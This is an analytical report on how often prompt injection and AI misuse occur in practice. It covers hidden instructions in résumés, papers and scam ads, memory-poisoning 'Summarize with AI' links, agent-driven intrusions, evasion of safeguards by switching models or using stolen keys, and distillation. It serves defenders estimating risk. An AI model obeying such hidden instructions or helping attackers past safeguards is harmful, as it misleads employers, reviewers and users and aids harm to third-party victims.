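Newer models often resist injection better than their predecessors, as Fable 5.1 did compared with Fable 5. But developers also train and protect newer models specifically against injection, and comparing two releases can't separate the effect of that work from the effect of greater general ability. The current data therefore support at most a weak link between capability and resistance, with many exceptions.

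Results from one setting may not carry over to another. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested ten models on two sets of tasks, disrupting their work in ways other than injection, and the models' rankings on the two sets were almost unrelated. A business that switches its email assistant to a more capable model should therefore test the new assistant with the business's own tools and data before giving it more permissions.

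## Applications that make decisions in one sector

When an employer screens applications with a language model, each applicant writes the résumé that the model judges and gains if the model is too generous. The same is true of an author whose paper goes to a reviewer who uses a chatbot, and of a seller whose advertisement goes to an AI moderator. Their text reaches the model as a normal part of the process, whereas an outsider who plants text on a web page depends on a useful agent reading it.

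Like the customers who talked chatbots into discounts, most people who attack these applications aren't hackers. They usually put white text on a white page, which the model can read but a human can't see. The text may be a command, such as an order to recommend the candidate, or a supposed fact, such as a list of skills. They can also reword the visible document in ways that models tend to favour.

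The restrictions that stop an email assistant from leaking files don't help much with applications that make decisions. A screening model with no access to private data and no way to send anything out can still rank the wrong candidate first.

### Job applications

Hiring has the best data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company. Their program looked for text that was too small or too pale to see, then asked GPT-5 whether each hidden passage was an attempt to manipulate the screening. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1 percent. (That is far more than the 48 injections promoting job candidates that Khodayari and Acharya found on the web, probably because applicants send their résumés straight to employers.)

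The 1 percent figure may be too low, as the researchers say, but it could equally be slightly too high. They ran a second detector, which compares the extracted text with a picture of the page, on 62,029 of the résumés and checked samples by hand. Their results imply that about 110 of the first detector's 793 flags in this group were false alarms, while the second detector found 41 real cases that the first had missed. They also checked 100 résumés that both detectors had passed and found no real cases, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate of up to about 3 percent.

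In more than 90 percent of the flagged résumés, the hidden text contained only facts, mostly lists of skills. About 140 résumés, or one in 1,400 of those studied, contained a hidden command. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019 to fool software that searched for matching words, so most of what the study counts is an old trick that may also work on the newer software. In the older of the two collections, the share of résumés flagged stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 percent until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024, and fell to 0.67 percent in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of getting caught caused the fall.

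Other estimates are much higher. In a survey by the hiring-software company Greenhouse, 41 percent of US job seekers admitted to using hidden text to get past AI filters (Fortune, 2025). But Greenhouse estimates that only 1 percent of applications contain it, according to The Independent. Both figures could be right, since someone who tried the trick once in 100 applications would count fully in the survey but barely raise the rate per application. Employers need the rate per application to know their exposure. The Independent also reports that the staffing company ManpowerGroup found hidden text in about 10 percent of the résumés scanned by its new AI system, but thinks the overall share is in single digits.

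Nobody seems to have confirmed that a hidden prompt got anyone a job. The hireEZ data don't include hiring decisions. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) repeats one applicant's claim of getting an interview within 24 hours of hiding a command in a résumé, but doesn't establish whether the command was the reason. Hiding a prompt can also backfire. *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* (Srivastava, 2026) describes a chief executive who found one in an application for a legal and compliance job.

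Ordinary defences against prompt injection would work poorly on résumés with hidden text. Zhang and colleagues tried three popular detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had hidden text. Two of the detectors look for commands, and they found only five and seven of the 100. The third found 87 but also flagged nearly all the honest applicants. Checking whether a human could see the text works much better and costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé.

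### Academic papers

Many publishers forbid researchers to use chatbots when they review papers for a conference or journal, but some reviewers do it anyway, and some authors try to exploit this by hiding instructions for the chatbot in their papers. In July 2025 reporters at Nikkei Asia found such instructions in 17 *preprints*, papers posted online before review, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 such preprints. Most of the instructions were requests for a positive review or for acceptance. Three included an outline for the whole review, with four outstanding strengths and a few easily fixed weaknesses. Many had identical wording, so the authors had probably copied it from each other.

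The real number is probably higher, because conferences don't usually make submissions public and authors can delete a prompt before their paper appears. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) scanned 3,257 papers accepted by the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and found no hidden prompts, although the organizers had reported some in accepted papers. The authors may have removed them from the final versions. ICLR (2026), another large conference, published a report on its 19,525 submissions that covers invented references and AI-written reviews but gives no figure for hidden prompts. None of these sources gives a rate of hidden prompts in the files that reviewers receive.

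Some authors said they hid prompts only to catch lazy reviewers. Lin doesn't believe this, because a trap could work without requesting praise, for example by requesting a review of a completely different paper. Murray did find one preprint with a fair trap, which asked any AI reviewer to include a harmless phrase. ICML also distinguishes such traps from self-serving hidden prompts. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it calls the self-serving kind scientific misconduct even where reviewers may not use AI, just as an author may not offer a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take one. ICML also lists prompt injection among the abuses that can lead to "cascading desk rejections" in 2026, so an author could lose other submissions as well.

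The conference then hid instructions in papers itself, which has produced the best evidence that hidden text affects real reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers picked two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction to use both in the review. They then looked for the phrases in reviews by people who had agreed not to use a language model. They caught 795 reviews, about 1 percent of all reviews, and rejected 497 papers submitted by those reviewers. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models had followed the instruction more than 80 percent of the time.

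An author's hidden prompt could have reached the same 795 reviews. It might not have worked as well, because asking a model to recommend a bad paper is a much bigger request than asking it to include an odd phrase. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested GPT-4o with a prompt taken from a real preprint, using two papers that a conference had rejected, and found no clear effect.

A larger laboratory test found a strong effect, but mostly for hidden requests to reject a manuscript, which its authors wouldn't make. In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) gave 180 medical manuscripts to four models, all now more than a year old. They recorded whether each model recommended acceptance, then hid a sentence in the manuscript asking for the opposite. The models changed their recommendation in 84.4 percent of the 720 trials, and in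 76.8 percent when the user told them to disregard any recommendation in the manuscript. The researchers conclude that such a warning makes no meaningful difference.

The models had accepted most of the papers to begin with, though, so in 643 of the trials the hidden sentence asked for a rejection. The results look different for the 77 trials in which it asked for acceptance:

| Hidden request | Trials | Changed, no warning | Changed, with warning |
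|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the paper | 643 | 550 (86%) | 522 (81%) |
| Accept the paper | 77 | 58 (75%) | 31 (40%) |

The warning nearly halved the success of the attack that authors actually use. For Claude Opus 4, it cut successful attacks from 15 to three out of 32. Some of the changes may have been ordinary inconsistency, because Tomazini and colleagues didn't ask the models to review the unaltered papers a second time.

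Authors who worry that hidden text will be detected can manipulate AI reviewers without it. The survey *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their science raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar tactic in hiring, where applicants add self-promotional text but no new qualifications. These are laboratory results, and real cases would be very hard to count because a paper polished to please a model looks much like one polished to please people.

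The traps can also lead reviewers to blame authors wrongly. The organizers of another conference, NeurIPS, also hid instructions in the papers they sent out for review in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer noticed an instruction, blamed the authors and at first rejected their paper. The reviewer withdrew the complaint after finding hidden prompts in a second paper.

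### Scam advertisements and malware

The clearest example of a professional attacker's work is a scam page that Unit 42 reported in December 2025. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement, and only one had to succeed. Some used invisible text, some used several languages, and some assembled the message only after the page had loaded. The scammer had labelled the methods in the code.

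Unit 42 believes this was the first reported attack of its kind and knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working advertisement checker. If one did, shoppers would lose money first, though the platform might have to refund them.

Malware writers have a similar motive, because security analysts use language models to examine suspicious programs. In 2025 the security company Check Point described prototype malware that instructed the model to report that no malware was present. The instruction failed against the two OpenAI models Check Point tried. Analysts can also run a suspicious program on an isolated machine and watch what it does, while a recruiter at the screening stage may have only the applicant's word.

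### Companies that want recommendations

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot can remember facts about a user from one conversation to the next. Microsoft (2026) found that some companies try to get assistants to remember them favourably by putting "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, its advice may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

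Unlike an instruction hidden in a web page, a prefilled request arrives as though the user had typed it. Training a model to distrust commands in web pages may therefore not lead it to distrust this request. The assistant's maker could help by having the assistant ask for confirmation before it stores anything from a prefilled request.

Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in links sent by email. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software makes the buttons easy to add. The count measures how many companies are trying this, but not how many people clicked. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several of the earlier reports. Microsoft describes an invented business that goes bankrupt after taking biased advice about cryptocurrency, but doesn't identify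 a real victim.

### Finance, health care, law and education

The 31 companies Microsoft identified included financial, health and legal services. One financial blog wanted assistants to treat it as the best source on cryptocurrency, and a health service wanted them to remember it as an expert. Bad advice on these subjects could harm a user far more than a poor choice of recipe site.

The other evidence from these sectors is thin. For medical publishing, Tomazini and colleagues' experiment shows what might happen, but Lin's search of medRxiv, a server for medical preprints, found no hidden prompts in July 2025. In law, a post on the Ohio Employer Law Blog describes how an employee could hide instructions in a workplace complaint to influence an AI summary of the allegations, but gives no actual case. In education, Murray found hidden prompts in two theses. The one Murray quotes is an instruction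 to replace every word with "cheater", which might annoy someone who used AI to summarize the thesis but wouldn't improve the student's mark. Lin also describes teachers' assignments with invisible instructions that make a chatbot put odd words, such as "Frankenstein" and "banana", into a student's essay.

None of these cases involves a model that approves loans, pays insurance claims, chooses treatments, grades exams or advises a court. People subject to those decisions have the same motive as job applicants and sometimes much more to gain. But an estimate of how often they try to manipulate the model would be little more than a guess from the hiring data. Banks and insurers can also often check an applicant's claims against independent records.

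### Sector or the value of the decision?

The recorded attempts look like this:

| Decision | Attacker's gain | Recorded attempts | Success outside tests | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | An interview | 2,030 of 196,682 résumés | None confirmed | Honest applicants, employers |
| Peer review | A publication | 18 preprints in one search | None confirmed | Other authors, readers |
| Advertisement review | Sales from a scam | One detailed case | None confirmed | Shoppers |
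| Malware analysis | A program that passes as safe | Individual samples | None confirmed | People who run the program |
| Recommendations | Customers | 50 prompts from 31 companies | Varied by assistant | Users, competitors |

The sectors can't be ranked by these numbers, because each number comes from a different kind of search. Only the hiring study has a proper denominator, and it also allows a comparison within one type of decision. Technology workers sent the most manipulated résumés only because they sent so many résumés, and their rate of manipulation was close to the average in both of the study's collections.

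The value of the job doesn't predict the rate well either. Executives and applicants for entry-level jobs both hid text more often than average, while managers did it least. Higher salaries might explain the rate among executives, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that beginners face more competition. Desperation may therefore matter as much as salary, but the differences are small, with most groups between about 0.6 and 1.4 percent.

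Attacks on peer review also differ by field. Lin found hidden prompts on arXiv, which many computer scientists use, but none on four preprint servers for medicine, biology, psychology and the social sciences. Publications presumably matter as much to a cardiologist's career as to a computer scientist's, but the computer scientists were more likely to know the trick, and perhaps to suspect that their reviewers used chatbots. Sector seems to predict attacks here because it reflects who knows the technique, and that knowledge can spread quickly. For example, a free plug-in already lets any company add the "Summarize with AI" button.

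The value of a decision may better explain how hard people try. The scammer who sold fake military glasses wrote 24 versions of one message, whereas most applicants only hid keywords. One scam is weak evidence, though, and none of these studies compares small and large decisions of the same kind, such as loans of $500 and $50,000.

The model's capability probably has little influence on where attacks concentrate. An applicant usually can't tell which model an employer uses, and sends the same résumé to all of them. An operator can learn more by asking what the people being judged stand to gain, whether they believe a model is reading, and what happens to them if they are caught. The operator also has to consider how much harm one wrong decision could do. A padded résumé may get one person an interview, where a few questions could expose the missing skills, but an approved scam can reach thousands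 of shoppers before anyone complains.

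## General assistants and coding agents used to commit attacks

In 2025 a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the operation may have affected at least 17 organizations in one month, including health-care providers and emergency services. Claude Code looked for ways in, collected passwords, sorted the stolen files and worked out how much ransom to ask for. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

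When a general assistant or coding agent is used to commit an attack, the attacker is the developer's customer or someone using a customer's stolen key, and the victims are third parties. The attacker wants the model to do its job well, unlike a job applicant who hides text in a résumé to make the model err.

### How developers find these accounts

Developers can normally monitor requests to their models, which gives them an advantage over the victims. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that investigates misuse, lists four sources of leads: automated detection tools, the staff who enforce the company's rules, outside partners, and public information. Investigators then review what the account did, try to work out who is behind it, and ban the account.

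Some of the automated tools are *classifiers*, programs that estimate whether a request belongs to a forbidden category. Others examine the account instead of the text, for example to check whether it is part of a network of fake accounts that share relays.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's September 2026 report, describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, at least 25,000 people talked to more than 4,700 invented partners played by Claude. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the deception.

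An attacker with a stolen key looks like the key's owner. Some business customers also use services that keep no record of their text, and a platform for virologists used one of these services to hide its traffic. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

Detection also depends on which attacks have been found before. After the 2025 extortion campaign, Anthropic began building a classifier for that type of attack. Anthropic would probably have then found more of these attacks even if the number of attempts had not increased.

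Developers then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel it found rather than typical ones. Such reports are therefore good evidence that a kind of attack happens, but a poor guide to how common it is.

### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closer to a systematic count. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose these from a larger number of banned accounts because they had enough detail to match each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques.

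Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks, and 560 (67 percent) used it to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5 percent) used it for *lateral movement*, which means moving from one machine to others after breaking into a network.

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

- **Threat (up to 35 points)** covers how clearly the user intended harm, how skilled the user was, and how the user tried to avoid detection. Claude itself graded the skill.
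- **Vulnerability (up to 35 points)** covers how much the model could contribute to the harm and how risky the interface is. Coding agents and the API, which lets other software use the model directly, get the most points for interface.
- **Impact (up to 30 points)** covers the actual or possible consequences.

Guru and colleagues add these parts, whereas the expected-loss formula multiplies its factors. Multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim, and the researchers want investigators to notice that person early. The score therefore ranks accounts by how much attention they deserve. It doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, and an account with 60 points isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one with 30.

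The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

The mix of techniques somewhat supports their view. Searches for user accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9 percent and automated data theft by 6.2 percent, while the development of malware and other tools fell by 12 percent. Apparently, more of the attackers were already inside a network when they asked for help. But these changes are small compared with the jump in scores, and the median account used 16 techniques in both halves. If many accounts were close to the boundary between low and medium risk, a slight change in behaviour, or in how the researchers graded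 it, could have moved many across it.

A rising share of risky accounts doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that the number of attackers is growing, because the share could rise while that number stayed the same.

### Does the interface matter?

Four-fifths of the accounts misused Claude Code, but accounts that used only the chat interface, only the API or only coding agents had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. The large share of Claude Code misuse may therefore not justify concentrating safety effort on coding agents. The similar risk profiles are surprising, because the score gives extra points for using the API and coding agents. Either those points are few, or the people who used only chat scored higher on something else.

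The 80 percent figure may be too high for banned accounts in general. A coding agent leaves a long trail of commands and files, while a chat may contain only a few questions. Because the researchers selected accounts with plenty of detail, their sample probably overrepresents Claude Code users. It would also help to know what share of Anthropic's honest customers use Claude Code, because if most of its heavy users do, attackers may have no special preference for it.

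The task the attacker gave the model was the best predictor of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The attacker's technical skill and the number of techniques correlated only weakly with risk (0.28 and 0.27).

### The espionage campaign of November 2025

A state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. The group, whose campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025, broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries.

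The attacker connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools and gave it targets. Claude Code scanned the targets' public services, exploited a flaw in a web server, collected keys from the internal network, and used them to reach further systems. It chose many of these steps itself and adapted when it came across unfamiliar software. People set the strategy and directed the final download of the stolen data.

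According to Anthropic, GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about the same number as many medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk accounts. The group was dangerous because it had built software that let the model carry out one step after another without waiting for a person, and a detector that counted techniques would have missed this.

Guru and colleagues expect this kind of software to become the main difference between high-risk attackers and the rest. A person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's September report, which complicates that prediction. Autonomy mainly makes attacks take less work, so targets that weren't previously worth the effort become worth trying. In the expected-loss formula, it increases the number of attempts more than the loss per success.

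### Nine months of cases

The September report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It has cases in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and the copying of Claude's abilities by competitors. These are some of the cyber cases:

| Attackers | Targets | What they obtained |
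|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organizations, many in Ukraine | Email from at least eight organizations, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organizations | Student data and citizens' records |
| One French-speaking activist | 42 organizations, many linked to European politics | Internal access to at least 14 of them |
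| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Software companies, an airline and others | More than a terabyte from one company, and data on about 200 customers of another |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies | Keys to several models, from one company |

All of these operations relied on familiar methods, namely stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing, but the model did work that would previously have required a team. The activist, for example, also used the model to build a database with tens of millions of rows of personal data, so that people could look up members of a political movement by name.

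The influence operations were mostly less successful. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little response from real readers. The operations that reached the most people had state media to distribute their material. For instance, a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic used Claude to write propaganda for a local radio station. (Anthropic found this operation only after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization.)

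The biology cases are harder to weigh. Anthropic doesn't assert that any of the scientists involved meant harm, and much of the research could lead to treatments or vaccines as well as weapons. One customer of an access reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The job took about an hour, while in the dating fraud Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Comparing the cases by message count would make the grant application look trivial, although misuse of such research could do far more harm than the fraud.

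### Distillation by competitors

*Distillation* means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do it with their own models, but Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies of doing it to Claude without permission. The companies typically obtained access through networks of fake accounts and stolen keys, sent Claude large numbers of tasks, saved its answers, and used them as training data. They particularly wanted its reasoning, which Claude normally shows only in summary. Anthropic published volumes for five of the companies:

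| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

(The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that the totals cover all 92 days.)

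Moonshot had the second-highest total, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. Some of this traffic consisted of requests from ordinary customers, which Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed to Claude instead of answering with the model the customer had chosen.

The five companies together account for about 190 million exchanges, or 80 times the number of messages in the dating fraud. A budget allocated by message count would go almost entirely to distillation. But the direct loss is commercial, and Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in presenting distillation as a safety problem. Still, in its own research, distilling a frontier model could help give the new model dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied answers contained little about those subjects, and Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the new model.

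OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes a similar attempt to extract its models' private reasoning. The operators had started by early July. They manipulated the models through ordinary interactions, without breaking into any database.

### Why the strongest models hardly appear

Attackers in the September report used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models except in one case of distillation, apparently by Zhipu. For someone who allocates safety effort by exposure, whether this justifies putting less effort into the most capable models depends on why Anthropic found so few cases.

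Differences in access could explain much of the gap. The public could use Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models throughout the nine months, while only vetted organizations had direct access to Mythos, and Fable reached the public partway through. If Fable handled 5 percent of Claude's traffic over the period, and attackers chose models in the same proportions as everyone else, a collection of 30 cases would include none on Fable about 21 percent of the time. At 10 percent of traffic, that chance would fall to 4 percent. These traffic shares are invented, and people outside Anthropic would need the real one to do the calculation properly.

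Stronger safeguards probably matter too, and Zhipu's case is the best evidence. Its researchers first tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities but gave up because Anthropic's safeguards interfered. They then moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker.

Two of the biology cases also suggest that safeguards lead users to switch models. A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, among the weakest models available. Anthropic attributes the use of weaker models to the filters on its stronger ones, though it doesn't describe any failed attempts to use a stronger model. The developers of the virologists' platform built it to send requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

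Lack of interest in the strongest models is a less likely explanation. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

Anthropic could also have missed some misuse. Customers with direct access to Mythos may legitimately search for security flaws, so someone using a stolen account could be hard to distinguish from its owner. If the version of Fable available over the summer passed risky cyber requests to an older Opus model, as Fable 5.1 does, some misuse that began on Fable may appear in Anthropic's records as misuse of Opus.

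The evidence doesn't separate these explanations well. It would help if Anthropic published how many malicious requests per million each model received and how many it blocked. In the meantime, Zhipu's case is a reason to keep Fable's safeguards despite a low count. If attackers stay away because the safeguards are strong, weakening them could bring the attackers back.

### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft report

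Many of the cases OpenAI published in 2026 are scams and influence operations. In August it banned accounts linked to a scam centre in Poipet, Cambodia, where criminals used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police calls, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank that apparently reached only small audiences.

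In another Russian operation, people used ChatGPT to help set up a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the centre's published work came from local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. ChatGPT was only one of the operation's tools, so banning the operators' accounts wouldn't necessarily have ended the operation.

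Google's reports focus more on hacking. In February 2026, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers who used AI to speed up phishing, malware development and research on their targets. By May, Google saw a shift towards use on an "industrial" scale. In September, it warned that AI was giving attackers with few resources the reach of a state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). In November, Google reported that attackers were increasingly using teams of autonomous AI agents.

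Google describes a trend close to the one Anthropic found, and its evidence is partly separate. Google draws on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins as well as misuse of its Gemini models, so it can see some attacks from the victim's side. But both companies benefit from concern about the problem. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) uses the November findings to promote a security product built on Gemini.

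The Russian espionage group in the table took control of hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' devices. Anthropic notes that Microsoft described this method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic later described how the group had used Claude in its operations, so the two companies' cases may overlap.

The companies may look for different things, and each chooses what to publish, so their reports don't show that propagandists prefer ChatGPT and hackers prefer Claude or Gemini.

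### Stolen keys and open models

Many attackers use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that more of the people OpenAI banned seemed to be doing this, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese influence operator did too. The dating fraud used Claude for the conversations, a smaller model to suggest replies to its human workers, and a third model for the pictures, so each developer would have seen only part of the scheme.

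Stolen keys make attackers even harder to shut out. The French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Other attackers buy access from resellers.

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model doesn't need an account, so no developer can see the requests or cut off access. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in November 2026 of "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency largely attributes the attackers' lower costs to widely available hacking frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers. These frameworks are programs, designed for security testing, that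 let a model carry out an attack step by step. The one receiving the most attention, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission.

A developer's count of misuse could therefore fall while the number of victims rises. Safeguards that push an attacker to another model can still reduce the harm if that model is worse at the task, though this benefit shrinks as open models improve. Anthropic estimates that the two weak models gave the bird-flu researcher mostly clerical help, and much less help than a stronger model would have given.

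Potential victims of cyberattacks can also protect themselves, whichever model the attacker uses. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. Fixing a known flaw blocks attacks on it whether the attacker has a stolen Claude key or a free model. No equivalent update protects people from a dangerous biological virus.

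## What attack counts can and cannot show

Expected loss is the number of attempts times the share that succeed times the loss per success. Defenders have to estimate these three factors from different records, and each estimate is prone to different errors.

### Attempts

Honeypots give clean records of attempts, but they mainly attract people who scan the whole internet for any available target. A criminal who wants a particular hospital's files will attack that hospital directly. *SoK*, a review of honeypot research (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), describes a "data desert" in which most decoys collect large volumes of crude, automated attacks and little else.

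Skilled attackers also look for signs that a machine is a decoy. One team cited in the review wrote 20 signatures for the default responses of common honeypots and used them to find more than 19,000 honeypots online. An attacker who suspects a decoy will probably try easy, familiar methods first and save a new one for a real target, so honeypots are least likely to record the attacks that defenders know least about.

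The traffic that arrives is hard to count. Counting campaigns instead of requests keeps a few busy addresses from dominating the total, but someone still has to judge which campaigns are hostile, as GreyNoise did for those that reached its Ollama decoys.

Security companies also have *telemetry*, the records their products send from customers' systems. These cover real targets, but only paying customers, and only the attacks that the product recognizes. A type of attack can seem to surge when companies start looking for it. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report for the security company VulnCheck, describes a large rise from 2024 in the number of software flaws that attackers were known to be using. The rise closely followed a push by three firms to catalogue flaws in plugins for WordPress, a popular program for running websites, so some of the rise may reflect better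 record-keeping.

Companies choose which findings to publish, and many sell protection against the attacks they describe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, notes that the misuse figures AI developers report depend on how much each developer invests in detection. A developer may therefore report the most misuse simply because it employs the most investigators.

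Even an accurate count doesn't show how common attacks are without a denominator, such as the number of deployments or conversations in which an attack could have happened. A thousand attempts in 10,000 conversations is one for every 10 conversations, but a thousand in 10 million is only one for every 10,000. Operators usually know how much their products are used but seldom publish the figures, so outsiders can't turn totals like Pillar Security's into a rate per conversation.

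### Successes that nobody notices

A success rate calculated from a defender's own logs is likely to be too low. Failed attacks often leave an obvious trace, such as a refusal or a blocked login, but successful ones may look like ordinary use, as the password resets on Instagram did for six weeks.

Some organizations don't know whether their AI systems have been breached. In IBM's 2025 survey of organizations that had suffered data breaches, 13 percent reported a breach of their AI models or applications and another 8 percent weren't sure, according to Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline*. Even if everyone else answered correctly, the true share could have been anywhere from 13 to 21 percent.

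Attempted and successful attacks can also change at different rates. DSIT and Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official survey of British organizations, found that 63 percent of businesses in the information and communication sector had identified a breach or attack in the past year, about the same as the 69 percent a year earlier. The share that had been victims of a cybercrime fell from 43 to 22 percent. The survey suggests that defences may be getting stronger. One sector in one year is a small sample, but a defender who tracked only attacks would have missed the drop in cybercrime.

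### How good defences hide risk

A well-guarded system may record few attacks because attackers have given up on it, as Zhipu's researchers did with Fable. As an invented example, suppose a guarded system faces ten attempts a year, 1 percent succeed, and each success costs £100,000, so the expected loss is £10,000 a year. Without the safeguards, half of all attempts would succeed, and word would spread until attackers made 1,000 attempts a year, raising the expected loss to £50 million. The safeguards would be worth almost £50 million a year, although the logs contain only ten attempts.

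Testers can estimate how often attacks would succeed without safeguards by attacking a copy of the system with its safeguards switched off. They have no comparable way to find out how many attackers would return if the safeguards were removed.

### Losses, and the rare very large one

About 43 percent of British businesses, or 612,000, identified a breach or attack in the year covered by the official survey. Their median estimate of the cost of the most disruptive one was £0. Three-quarters estimated £200 or less, and one in 20 estimated more than £4,000. Only 40 percent had reported their most disruptive incident to anyone outside the organization.

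In 2025 a single attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut down its assembly lines and harmed more than 5,000 other organizations. Computer Weekly reports an estimate that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. If all 612,000 businesses had lost £200 each, the total would have been about £122 million, less than a fifteenth of the £1.9 billion estimate.

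The real total for those businesses must be higher, because a few lost far more than £200, but the survey can't show how much higher. DSIT and the Home Office acknowledge that very costly crimes are too rare and too varied for a survey of this size to measure well.

Other collections of losses are similarly lopsided. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) examines attacks on cryptocurrency services that run without a central operator. Fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80 percent of the losses in its data. Insurers have few cyber catastrophes to study, so *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) uses smaller events to learn about them. Its claims data for 2020 to 2024 contain only four catastrophes but more than 150 "kittens", minor incidents that each hit several victims.

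Averages from short records are almost useless for estimating rare, large losses. Suppose a disaster costing £1 billion has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, so that the expected loss is £10 million a year. A ten-year record has about a 90 percent chance of containing no disaster, which would make the average loss zero. If the record contained one disaster, the average would be £100 million a year, ten times too high, so no ten-year record would give roughly the right answer.

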